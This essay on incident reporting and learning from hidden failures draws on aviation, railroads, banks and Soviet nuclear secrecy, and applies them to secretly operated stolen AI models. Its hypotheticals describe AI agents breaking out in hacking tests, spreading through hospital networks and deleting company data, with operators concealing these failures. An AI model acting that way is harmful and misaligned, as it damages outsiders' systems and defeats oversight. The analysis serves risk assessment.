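Aviation has shown that people will report their own mistakes if the system is designed to let them. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. Its analysts can phone the sender with questions before they remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the sender's name.

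Federal rules bar the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from using these reports in enforcement. A pilot who broke a rule by accident can also avoid a penalty by proving they sent a report within ten days, unless the FAA has found another violation by the pilot in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still attached.

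Under this arrangement, NASA knows who sent a report for long enough to check the story and fill in gaps, which it couldn't do if the report were anonymous. Other pilots then read an account that doesn't name anyone. Wei and Heim (2025) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that few systems try to combine learning with punishment because people stop volunteering information if they expect a fine. The FAA maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

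Such systems can capture a large share of events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%. An airliner's collision with a goose has several witnesses who can report it without fear, while a failure on a secret operator's own machines has no witnesses outside the group.

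A similar system for AI could help declared operators, and McGregor argues that AI needs the same blameless culture. But stealing weights is a crime, so a system with aviation's exclusions would send the thief's report and name to the police. Removing that exclusion would be a substantial change, because aviation's protection covers mistakes made in a lawful job, such as flying at the wrong altitude, while a secret operator would need forgiveness for having the model at all. A government that promised this would make theft less risky, and it would have to hide the theft from the company whose weights were stolen.

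A lawful but silent operator is a better candidate for confidential reporting. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could tell a neutral body about a failure and answer its questions without being named in public. The body could also ask how many runs the company had made, which would help turn a count of failures into a rate.

### A channel between governments

In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel would be useful mainly for emergencies that cross borders. A private group would have to confess to its own government before using it, but a state body that secretly ran another country's model might persuade its government to send a warning.

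The channel would identify the sending government from the start, but that government might hide its own part in the incident. Suppose one of its agencies loses control of an AI agent running on stolen American weights, and the agent starts spreading through hospital networks in both countries. The government could send the Americans a list of affected addresses and the traces the agent leaves behind, and present itself as another victim. If the list included hospitals that had not yet noticed anything, or if the government described the agent's methods before anyone had studied them, the Americans would want to know how it had found out.

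The American side could use such a warning even if it doubted parts of it. Hospitals could search their networks for the traces and disconnect infected machines within hours, regardless of who had caused the incident. Working out which model was responsible would be much harder. The sending government would have strong reasons to leave that out, and without it the model's developer would not know that one of its models had failed. The Americans might also suspect a trick, such as an attempt to learn which hospital systems they could monitor, so they could test the list of traces on a few machines before using it more widely. They would have no way to check a claim that the agent's origin was unknown.

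## Studies of railroads, banks and rocket launches that learned from others' failures

A secret operator can read a lot about its model, but this helps only if it then runs the model differently, and nobody has been able to observe whether one does. Researchers have, however, studied whether railroads, banks, airlines and surgeons improved after other people's failures, an effect they call vicarious learning. All of these worked in the open, so the findings apply to a secret operator only by analogy.

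### How much other people's failures helped

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory. When a railroad was far from this level, it benefited less from its own accidents and more from those of other railroads. Their explanation is that a company near its target makes small changes to what it already does, while one far from it looks for ideas elsewhere.

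*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same industry and years, found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. Much of this learning came through outside agencies, which investigated accidents, made recommendations and prompted new regulations. The agencies' recommendations helped more than their analyses. The study extends the same two researchers' first study, so it is not an independent replication.

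Banks also seem to have learned from one another. In *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) examined whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive after other banks and thrifts (savings institutions) failed or nearly failed. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped it more than distant ones. Other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures, while thrifts' near-failures and failures had the same effect.

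*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of the field, suggests why near-failures can be more useful than outright failures. People forget a failed bank once it disappears, but a bank that recovers can still explain what it did. The review also covers airlines, which learned from their own accidents and from other airlines', and heart surgeons, whose results improved as their colleagues had more failed operations. It suggests that surgeons tend to blame their own failures on things they could not control and a colleague's failures on what the colleague did. If so, a secret operator might learn readily from Anthropic's mistakes, since it has no reason to make excuses for Anthropic.

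The research on rockets offers less evidence about learning from others. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study in strategy+business, after a year organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. These are statistical model estimates and concern the launchers' own failures, so they don't measure how much a reader of someone else's report remembers.

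The launch study had good data because a failed launch is "high profile and hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Researchers could therefore count both successes and failures, which nobody can do for AI agents.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Some of the apparent learning may be an artifact of the statistical method. A common method predicts an organisation's next result from its running totals of successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested this method on random data in which no learning could occur and still found strong evidence of learning.

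The problem is visible in a list of results. Each run of successes ends with a failure, so for a given number of past failures, the next failure comes when the total of successes is highest. The method therefore makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure and past failures appear to lower it.

The same method showed learning in real data on US liver transplants, but only about half as much as in the random data. A better method, which used the most recent operations instead of running totals, showed little sign of learning.

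*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the 2007 railroad study, the launch study and an airline study among those that used similar methods. It did not rerun them, and their other adjustments may have reduced the problem. Its own tests also concern organisations learning from their own failures. A railroad's results do not determine how many accidents other railroads have, so the findings on vicarious learning should avoid the worst of the error. But a running total of other railroads' accidents can only go up. If trains are getting safer for an unrelated reason, such as better brakes, the rising total will coincide with falling accident costs. It seems reasonable to believe that others' failures helped, but not to put much weight on estimates of how much.

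Interviews and fieldwork are less encouraging than the statistics. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), staff at a national space research centre described largely informal and inconsistent ways of learning from such failures. This lowers estimates of the harm done by a secret operator's silence, because some declared operators would have read its report and changed nothing, much as OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion and restarted its tests.

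### The same model in different conditions

Kim and Miner argue that local failures were valuable because banks could find out about them more easily and the lessons applied better to their own business. Distance hardly matters for an incident report on the internet, so its value to a secret operator depends on whether the lessons apply.

These studies apply unusually well in one respect, because a stolen copy of Mythos 5 has exactly the same weights as Anthropic's, while two banks in the same town have different managers, customers and loans. But the copies' tasks and tools may differ more than those of neighbouring banks. If the group uses its copy only to write malicious software, it can learn little about its daily work from the freight company's report about deleted orders, and much more from a report of a hacking test without safeguards.

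A secret operator would have to separate what a report shows about the model from what it shows about the setting, as with the reports on Mythos 5. The banks could not divide a neighbouring bank's failure as cleanly, but they also didn't have to work out which part of it they had inherited.

### Detail, and someone to ask

Dahlin and colleagues report that airlines learned more from accidents with complex causes than from those with simple ones. A complex accident provides more to study and is harder to dismiss as pilot error. Operators can learn in this way from Anthropic's long accounts of the 2026 incidents, but not from a database entry that names only the product and the damage.

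Near misses are harder to learn from because somebody first has to recognise and record them. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch. The mission succeeded, so NASA did little to investigate, and the next year the same kind of event led to the loss of Columbia and its crew. Other organisations had little chance of learning from a near miss that NASA itself had overlooked.

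*Coactive Vicarious Learning* (Myers, 2018) criticises earlier research for treating vicarious learning as one-way observation and imitation, when much of it depends on the relationship between the people involved. A bank manager, for example, can ask a colleague across town which loans went bad first, and the colleague may mention something nobody thought to write down. A secret operator can only observe and imitate, so it can't ask about what even a detailed report leaves out.

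It can replace part of that conversation with experiments on its copy. These resemble flight simulators, which Kristina Dahlin, one of the railroad researchers, mentions in Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think* as a way for pilots to prepare for crises they have never had. But a simulator is useful only if somebody knows which crisis to simulate, and the operator would often have learned that from the conversation.

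The railroad findings suggest that a short recommendation can be more useful than a long explanation. A secret operator can follow Anthropic's advice to check every route to the internet before a test without understanding why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. But a railroad also had to follow regulations introduced after an accident, even if none of its managers had read about the accident. A secret operator has no inspector pressing it to act on the advice.

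### The reader's own experience

Experience can make other people's failures more useful. A review by Dahlin and colleagues cites a study in which heart surgeons learned more from colleagues' failures when they had failures of their own to compare them with. Madsen and Desai likewise found that prior experience affected how well launch organisations learned. But experience isn't enough by itself. The review also describes 16 clinics that adopted a new kind of heart surgery and improved at different speeds, even after the researchers accounted for experience.

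A state laboratory with thousands of agent runs and its own engineers might learn a lot from a technical report, but five people with a stolen model and a few hundred runs could read the same report and fail to recognise the problem in their own logs.

A secret operator would also find it hard to tell whether it was doing badly. The railroads that learned most from others were far from their aspiration levels, and they could compare their accidents with other railroads'. Anthropic's rough figure of one break-in per 23,500 test runs is one of the few figures a secret operator could use for such a comparison. An operator with one break-in in 500 runs might have a dangerous setup, an unusually hard set of tasks or bad luck.

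Dahlin describes learning as the product of opportunity, willingness and ability, so "if one of them is zero, learning is zero". Publicity gave railroads some of that willingness. They invested more in safety, for example in new track, after accidents that drew press attention. A secret operator gets no bad press under its own name, but it badly wants to avoid discovery, so it would probably pay most attention to failures that could expose it, such as an agent that contacts a stranger from the operator's own server. It would have less reason to fix a failure that quietly damages someone else's data, so it could become better at hiding without becoming much safer for outsiders.

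### Why missing failures make risky practices look good

The studies above cover failures that people could see. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, examines what happens when most of the failures have disappeared. Managers can study only the companies that still exist. Among those, a risky practice can appear to improve performance even if it had no average effect across all the companies that tried it.

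This happens because risky companies tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious ones end up in the middle. Business books cover the big successes, but the failures close down or change their approach, and information about what they tried becomes scarce.

Suppose 100 firms each put all their money into one product. Sixty lose $1 million each and close, while the other 40 make $9 million each. Another 100 firms spread their money across several products and make $3 million each. Observers can see all the surviving firms but only six of the 60 that closed.

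| | All 100 single-product firms | The 46 that observers can see | The 100 cautious firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that failed | 60 (60%) | 6 (13%) | 0 |
| Average profit | $3 million | About $7.7 million | $3 million |

On average, the risky practice earned exactly as much as the cautious one, so even someone who cared only about average profit would have no reason to prefer it. It also ruined most of the firms that tried it. Yet an observer would think it earned more than twice as much and seldom failed.

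Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school about Denrell's work, explains that researchers could correct statistically for the missing firms, but that people also describe the same behaviour differently depending on the result. They call a bold decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it failed. So even someone who finds a failed firm may not notice that it did the same thing as the successful ones.

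### When this applies to hidden AI failures

Denrell's argument applies to companies that run AI openly and publicise only their successes. Suppose some of them let agents change live systems without human approval, which saves time on most days but occasionally causes a disaster. A company that saved thousands of hours has a reason to announce it, while one whose agent deleted its customer orders has legal reasons to keep quiet. Other companies and secret operators would then see mostly successes. A secret operator might copy the practice because it looked safe, then have a failure of its own and hide that too.

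The argument applies differently to the secret operators' own results, because their successes are hidden too. Suppose 100 secret groups let their agents work without approval, and 60 had serious failures and 40 did not. The public would see none of these results, and the mix of successes and failures among the declared companies would look the same as before. Observers would have less evidence, and almost none about running the model without the developer's external safeguards, but hiding both outcomes would not by itself make success look more common. If secret groups fail more often than declared ones, however, an estimate of the model's overall failure rate would still be too low, because it would leave out the most dangerous conditions.

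The bias returns if secret successes become public more easily than secret failures. A state laboratory might use a stolen model to design a new material and publish the result as its own work. Other laboratories would see a small team that had made rapid progress with few visible controls, but not three similar teams whose agents had ruined months of research.

Secret failures could also be more likely to become public than secret successes. If five of the 60 failures damaged other people's systems and investigators traced them, while all 40 successes stayed hidden, every known case would be a failure and the practice would look worse than it was. Among criminals, this may be more likely than the reverse, because they have little reason to advertise a stolen model that works well.

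Readers of incident databases face something close to Denrell's problem in reverse, because the databases collect failures and leave out ordinary successful use. Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, which doesn't explain their success. Similarly, every agent that deleted a company's files had permission to delete files, but so did many agents that caused no trouble. A reader would need to compare the two groups to find out whether the permission was the problem.

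Knowing how many organisations tried a practice would help with all of these errors. In the earlier example, an observer who knew that 100 firms had started but could find only 46 would at least wonder about the other 54. Nobody knows how many secret operators have started.

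## Soviet nuclear accidents kept secret while Western reports were read

The Soviet Union resembled a secret operator of frontier AI models in that it could read what the United States published about American nuclear accidents, while it hid many of its own accidents from foreigners, the Soviet public and sometimes the staff of its power stations. Unlike such an operator, it never hid that it had nuclear power stations, so outsiders could count them even when they didn't know about the accidents.

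### What Soviet specialists took from Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water supply. Americans then published the story in "agonizing detail", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* put it.

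There is little evidence of which Soviet specialists read these accounts or what they thought of them. Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, talked to the head of the Soviet ministry of electrical power that summer. Hendrie (1979) describes the meeting in a letter but doesn't say whether Three Mile Island came up. The following year, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences assured magazine readers that nuclear power plants were "stars in the daytime", according to JPRS (1989), a US government translation service.

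The Soviet Union gained another source of foreign reports in September 1984, when it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency's incident reporting system, which the agency had begun planning after the Three Mile Island accident. According to Tolstykh's *Nouvelle orientation de l'action coopérative pour la sûreté nucléaire (AIEA-IRS)*, only participating countries received the reports, and each decided which of its own incidents were important enough to report. Soviet officials could therefore read reports that the public could not, while still choosing what to disclose.

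The Soviet Union's failures to act are better documented. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) concludes that the country had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island. The lessons it lists are to review operating experience systematically, strengthen technical staff and training at the plants, and improve the design of operators' controls. *Implications of the Chernobyl nuclear accident*, in Resources, came to the same conclusion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*, an American regulator just back from the Soviet Union said in 1987 that Soviet experts were going through much the same reassessment as the Americans had after Three Mile Island in 1979.

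The lessons of Three Mile Island about training and reviewing past incidents applied to any reactor, even if the stuck valve itself had little to do with the Chernobyl type, which had a very different design. Money may have been a bigger obstacle to learning than the difference in design. *Political Fallout* (2014), which draws on Ukrainian archives, cites a 1983 document in which a ministry acknowledged safety problems at nuclear plants but counted their cost only as losses from repair shutdowns. Officials who counted costs this way had little reason to spend money on safety because of an accident abroad. They seem to fit Dahlin's point that learning needs willingness as well as opportunity.

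### Warnings at Leningrad and Ignalina

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a design the Soviet Union used at five power stations. The design had two dangerous faults. When cooling water turned to steam, the chain reaction could speed up, which made more steam. The rods that operators lowered to stop the reaction had graphite sections underneath, and if the rods started from their highest position, the graphite could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

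The general danger from steam was publicly known. Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* quotes a 1975 American textbook that describes how such a reactor could run away until its core melted. Plant staff needed to know whether and under what conditions their own reactor behaved like this. They read in the RBMK's design documents that steam would slow the reaction, although measurements from 1973 onwards showed that it could speed the reaction up as the fuel aged.

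On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, Leningrad Unit 1, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. A ministry commission set up after the accident seems to have known that this explanation was inadequate, because in 1976 it called for urgent work on the emergency shutdown system and the effect of steam. A later Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, found that the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes. The operating staff at Chernobyl, who had a fuel accident at Unit 1 in 1982, never learned them either.

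According to an account in Nuclear Engineering International, regulations added after the Leningrad accident required operators to shut down the reactor if its reactivity margin fell below 15 rods. The margin is roughly a measure of how much control-rod capacity remains in the core. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them keep power evenly spread through the core, and didn't know that a low margin could also make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

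In April 1986 the Chernobyl staff broke the rule during a test. A calculation after the accident put the margin at eight rods just before the explosion. The operators probably didn't know the figure at the time, since the plant's computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it and had become unreliable during the test.

The study of American railroads found that recommendations helped more than analyses of accidents, but Chernobyl is a reason to be careful with that finding. People are more likely to bend a rule under pressure if they think it exists only to keep things running smoothly. If a group with a stolen AI model copied Anthropic's instructions about internet access without reading the reasons for them, it might drop the instructions the first time they got in the way.

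Engineers discovered the fault in the rods by experiment in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and Chernobyl's Unit 4, the one that later exploded. In December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the design, warned that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150. It never imposed the limit, and the IAEA reports that the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the conditions for a dangerous surge would never arise.

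Complying with the limit might not have been enough. The Soviet commission calculated that operators could have done so and still reached a margin of only three to five rods. The Kurchatov Institute had proposed better remedies, including redesigned rods, which the commission thought might have prevented the accident.

Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for what happened after Leningrad but only a partial one for what happened after Ignalina. Officials concealed the cause of the Leningrad accident from people who needed to know it. After Ignalina they circulated a warning that didn't make clear how serious the danger was, and nobody followed it up. Even if a secret operator reported a fault in an AI model, other operators might ignore the report too.

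A published report would at least have reached people outside the Soviet system. Foreign reactor physicists had no stake in the design and no production targets to meet, so they would probably have asked awkward questions about shutdown rods that could speed up a reaction. This can't be proved, but foreign analysts did work out the fault themselves after 1986, once they had some data.

### What the Soviet delegation left out in Vienna

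Soviet experts presented the first published account of the Chernobyl accident at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the operators and didn't disclose the fault in the control rods. Yet on May 1, five days after the explosion, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute had told its director that the causes were the core's design and a poor understanding of its physics, not the operators' actions. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and based their own first report on it.

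But the delegation had released enough figures for others to check its story. Some foreign analysts calculated that steam alone could hardly have produced such a violent surge, so they looked for another cause and settled on the control rods. According to CIA files, experts at the US Department of Energy thought the surge might have accelerated when the operators tried to shut the reactor down. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

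A co-author of the 1991 Soviet report told Nuclear Engineering International that he and his colleagues already knew of the foreign calculations when they challenged the official version in 1989. In 1992 the agency shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design, though it still judged some of the operators' actions harshly. It acknowledged that its first account would have been different if the delegation had revealed the features of the rods.

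The Vienna account was misleading and took six years to correct, but outsiders could correct it because it included measurements. Someone who secretly runs a stolen model publishes no account, so other researchers have nothing to recalculate, and the operator's failures might never be correctly explained.

Less than a month and a half after the explosion, Soviet engineers announced measures to make the other RBMKs safer, including extra neutron absorbers, a doubling of the minimum margin to 30 rods, and keeping most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The commission noted that several of the main repairs, including longer rods and a faster shutdown system, had been proposed before the accident. The accident therefore changed the engineers' willingness to act much more than their knowledge of what to fix.

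### Kyshtym and the American waste tanks

The silence about Leningrad and Ignalina was most dangerous to people in the Soviet Union, because no other country ran RBMK reactors. The Kyshtym explosion of 1957 is a better case for judging what outsiders lose from secrecy, because the United States stored similar waste.

In September 1957 the cooling failed on a tank of liquid waste at a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded, and the fallout contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people away. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the plant's own city did not appear on maps.

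Western newspapers carried vague reports of a Soviet nuclear accident in 1958. By the early 1960s the CIA had information that something serious had happened in the area, but it did not tell the public. In 1977 an American campaign group obtained some of the agency's files under the Freedom of Information Act. The files supported the reports of a disaster but did not establish its cause.

By then Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, had described the disaster in *New Scientist* in November 1976. He seems to have assumed Western experts already knew about it, but John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish.

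Medvedev responded by going through Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had published studies of how radioactive strontium and caesium moved through lakes, plants and animals, without explaining where the contamination came from. The lakes were too large and the animals too numerous for a deliberate experiment, and the species suggested that the site was in the Urals. *Political Fallout* describes his 1979 book as based on rumours, which is a little unfair to this research. American scientists still disagreed. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory thought nuclear waste had probably exploded, while some at Los Alamos doubted it. The Soviet government did not confirm the explosion until 1989.

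At Hanford, in Washington state, the US government had 177 underground tanks of waste from making plutonium. In 1990 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify the tanks that might release waste because of rising temperature or pressure. The timing suggests that the Soviet disclosure of Kyshtym could have mattered, but the Americans also had their own reasons to worry. One tank was periodically releasing hydrogen, and others contained ferrocyanide, which can explode if it gets hot and dry enough. The disclosure may have made the danger easier to believe without changing the technical assessment of any particular tank.

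The rumours alone were probably of little use to an engineer. Someone responsible for a tank at Hanford needed to know what chemicals the Soviet tank had held, how hot they had become and how long the cooling had been off. For more than 30 years, outsiders could say with confidence only that a large area of the Urals had been contaminated. People who investigate a break-in by an unidentified AI agent may likewise have good evidence of the damage but very little evidence of the cause.

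### How safe the Soviet programme looked from outside

Kyshtym was a military accident, but Western knowledge of civilian reactors was also incomplete. According to *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the US regulator's information for 1971 to August 1984 covered just two significant incidents at foreign reactors and 149 potentially significant ones. These figures are for all foreign countries, not just the Soviet Union.

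*The Soviet Syndrome*, by Motyl and Karatnycky, described documents about nuclear accidents that dissidents in the Soviet bloc were circulating in 1979. Such accounts were hard to check. In 1980, the Christian Science Monitor wrote that one uncertain report gave readers little to go on and merely raised suspicions. A blog post, *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, reports that Soviet power reactors had at least thirteen serious accidents before Chernobyl, all unknown abroad. The figure appears to come from a book, and it depends on what counts as serious.

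Hendrie's letter shows how misleading the gaps could be. Soviet officials had described a newer type of reactor, with a full concrete containment and three sets of emergency cooling pumps. Hendrie judged its safety "equivalent or better" by American standards and understood that the Soviet Union had more or less standardised on it. That may have been a fair judgement of that reactor, but the letter doesn't mention the RBMK, which had already had an accident at Leningrad. Chernobyl's Unit 4, also an RBMK, went into service more than four years after the letter.

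So the chairman of the American regulator formed a favourable impression from the design his hosts chose to discuss. Someone assessing an AI model could make the same mistake if the only operators who talk about it are those who run it with all its external safeguards.

### What changed after 1986

The Soviet government also tried to control the news about Chernobyl itself. *Political Fallout* cites a circular of May 8, 1986, which told party propagandists that the public was being promptly and fully informed, and instructed them to destroy the circular after reading it. But the radioactive cloud had already brought the accident to the world's attention (Marples 1986), setting off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant on April 28, before Moscow had announced anything.

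Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to give early notice of a nuclear accident if radiation could cross its borders and affect another country's safety. They did so partly because the Soviet Union had failed to notify anyone promptly, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*. The convention covers emergencies, not accident prevention or the daily operation of reactors. It would not have required notice of the discovery at Ignalina, which involved no release of radiation. It might not have required notice of the Kyshtym accident either, because most of the fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union. The planned channel for AI incidents between the United States and China may well have the same limitation.

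The IAEA's incident reporting system is better suited to near misses. By the end of 1986 it had received 247 reports, including 59 from countries outside the OECD. Tolstykh found that design faults were the most common main cause, at 18.7%, just ahead of operating errors at 17.5%. But the reports varied so much in quality that the agency could draw few broad conclusions in its first general review. Experts recommended better reports and faster distribution. The IAEA now manages the system with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and each country appoints the people who may submit and pass on reports.

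The companies and state bodies that run nuclear plants also founded their own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, at a meeting in Moscow in 1989. Its members send teams to inspect one another's plants and exchange incident reports, and they keep most of the results confidential. Confidentiality gives operators a reason to be frank, and the inspections allow visitors to notice what a written report leaves out.

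An arrangement of this kind for AI, like private sharing between AI companies, would exclude many lawful users as well as secret operators. The nuclear industry loses less by keeping reports among members, because nuclear power plants are expensive and conspicuous, and there are only a few hundred of them.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Reactors of one design share faults, much as copies of one model do, but an RBMK also changed as its fuel aged. At Chernobyl's Unit 1, steam slightly slowed the reaction when the fuel was fresh but strongly sped it up later. Copies of a model have identical weights until somebody trains them further, but their behavior still depends heavily on the situation, as the test results for Mythos 5 showed. A warning about either a reactor or a model is much more useful if it describes the conditions under which the fault appears.

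A more important difference is who hid the fault from whom. After the Leningrad accident, officials and designers hid a fault from the people who ran the reactors, whereas a thief with stolen weights hides faults from the company that designed the model. The Leningrad case is therefore closer to an AI developer that conceals a serious flaw from its own customers. The Soviet state also owned every RBMK and could order repairs to all of them once it decided to act, while Anthropic could not repair a stolen copy of its model.

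Nuclear accidents are also easier to detect from a distance than AI incidents. In 1986 foreign laboratories could tell from the mixture of radioactive substances in the air that a reactor had failed, and from the wind roughly where it was. The traces an AI agent leaves in a clinic's booking system may not even reveal which model was responsible. Physical traces don't always help with smaller nuclear accidents or those at weapons plants. It took more than three decades to settle what had happened at the weapons plant near Kyshtym.

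Finally, outsiders knew that the Soviet Union had a large nuclear programme. A country that runs dozens of reactors for years and reports almost no accidents gives people reason to doubt its record, and some Western journalists doubted the Soviet one before Chernobyl. They could compare it with the records of countries that published more and roughly guess what was missing. Outsiders can't do this for a secret operator of an AI model, because they don't know that it is running one.

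## How one silent operator changes others' estimates of a model's risk: a worked example

Outsiders who doubted the Soviet accident record could at least count the reactors. For an AI model, the corresponding figure is its exposure, or how much it is used. A secret operator leaves both its failures and its exposure out of the record, and the calculation below shows how much this changes other people's estimates of the model's risk. The numbers of runs, failures and reports in the main example are all invented, and later invented numbers are marked as illustrative.

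### A formula for the reported rate

Anyone who estimates a model's failure rate from public reports is working with this fraction:

reported rate = (failures × reporting probability) ÷ known exposure

The reporting probability is the share of failures that become public, and the known exposure is the number of runs by declared operators that outsiders can count.

Suppose declared operators make 10 million agent runs in a year, and the model fails once per million runs, or 10 times. If half of those failures are publicly reported, there are 5 reports, and the reported rate is 0.5 per million. An assessor who knows the reporting probability can divide the reported rate by it (0.5 per million ÷ 0.5) to get the true rate of 1 per million.

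A real assessor's estimate would seldom be this accurate, because chance alone would make the number of reports vary from 2 to 9 in most years. A wrong guess about the share of failures that become public matters as much. Someone who believed that share was only a quarter would double the estimate to 2 per million.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with real data in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. They compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use, rather than estimating an absolute rate, because their sources measure such different things. Their incident index combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on content and accounts that broke the rules. Their use index combined the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text processed and business spending.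 From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose almost fourfold and the use index about nineteenfold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues then repeated the calculation without one or two of the data sources at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The result doesn't depend on any single source, but this check can't detect failures missing from all of them. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often AI fails inside companies, which want to protect their reputations. Their figure for business spending also leaves out models that companies run in-house.

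### Adding the secret operator

A secret operator makes another 0.5 million runs a year and reports nothing. If its copy of the model also fails once per million runs, it can expect half a failure a year. The expected total rises to 10.5 failures a year, of which the secret operator hides about 5%.

The estimated rate doesn't change, because the operator hides its runs along with its failures. Ten failures in 10 million runs is the same rate as 10.5 in 10.5 million. The operator's silence does leave out 5% of the total, but that is small compared with the other uncertainties. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of a factor of two in their harm estimates and 1.5 in their exposure estimates.

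If the secret operator has instead removed the model's safeguards and its copy fails 40 times per million runs, it has 20 failures out of a total of 30, so it hides two thirds of the failures. The rate of 40 is invented but plausible, because Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, or 43 per million.

Even so, the estimate of 1 per million is still correct for ordinary use, and a freight company that runs the model with the developer's safeguards can rely on it. But people don't know that the same model fails 40 times as often in a harsher setting. Developers need to know this when they decide how heavily to guard the weights, and so do approved partners who use a version without the usual classifiers.

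A single average for all users would not help either. Thirty failures in 10.5 million runs is about 2.9 per million, which is nearly three times the declared operators' rate and about one-fourteenth of the secret operator's.

An assessor would do better to ask about the two settings separately. Mengesha and colleagues recommend fixing four things before counting anything: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For this model, the assessor could ask how many agent runs with the developer's safeguards led to a break-in during 2026, and how many runs without them did.

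Public reports can help answer the first question, but they contain very little information about secret runs. There may be no secret operator, or there may be one who has made a thousand runs or a million. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100. Any figure for the model without safeguards has to come mainly from people who openly run it that way.

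### When victims report some of the failures

Suppose 5 of the secret operator's 20 failures harm outsiders who report them, and investigators recognise the model from the traces it left without learning who was running it. The public record now contains 10 reports, but the known exposure is still 10 million runs. An assessor who applies the usual correction for unreported failures estimates 2 failures per million runs, which makes ordinary use look twice as risky as it is.

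| Illustrative case | Actual failures | Public reports | Failures the secret operator keeps hidden | Estimated rate for ordinary use (true rate: 1 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared operators only | 10 | 5 | None | 1 per million |
| Secret operator, same failure rate | 10.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 per million |
| Secret operator, 40 failures per million | 30 | 5 | 20 | 1 per million |
| The same, but victims report 5 failures | 30 | 10 | 15 | 2 per million |

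The last case is odd because the public has more information than before but a worse estimate. Before the leak, the estimate was right for ordinary use and did not cover the harsher setting. After the leak, it is wrong for ordinary use and still far below the secret operator's rate of 40.

The assessor can correct the error by separating the failures from the two settings. If the five reports with an unknown operator go in a separate category, five remain for the declared operators and the estimate returns to 1 per million. The separate category can't give a rate, because the assessor doesn't know how many runs produced those failures, but it does show that the model can fail in this way. Learning the size of the secret operation would not correct the error if the reports stayed combined, because ten reports over 10.5 million runs is almost the same rate as ten over 10 million.

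Existing research data make this separation possible, but not automatic. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. Its coding rules record separately who provided an AI system and who deployed it, and whether news accounts name each party, only describe it or leave it unknown. Under these rules, a break-in by a stolen copy of Mythos 5 would probably have Anthropic as the named provider and an unknown deployer.

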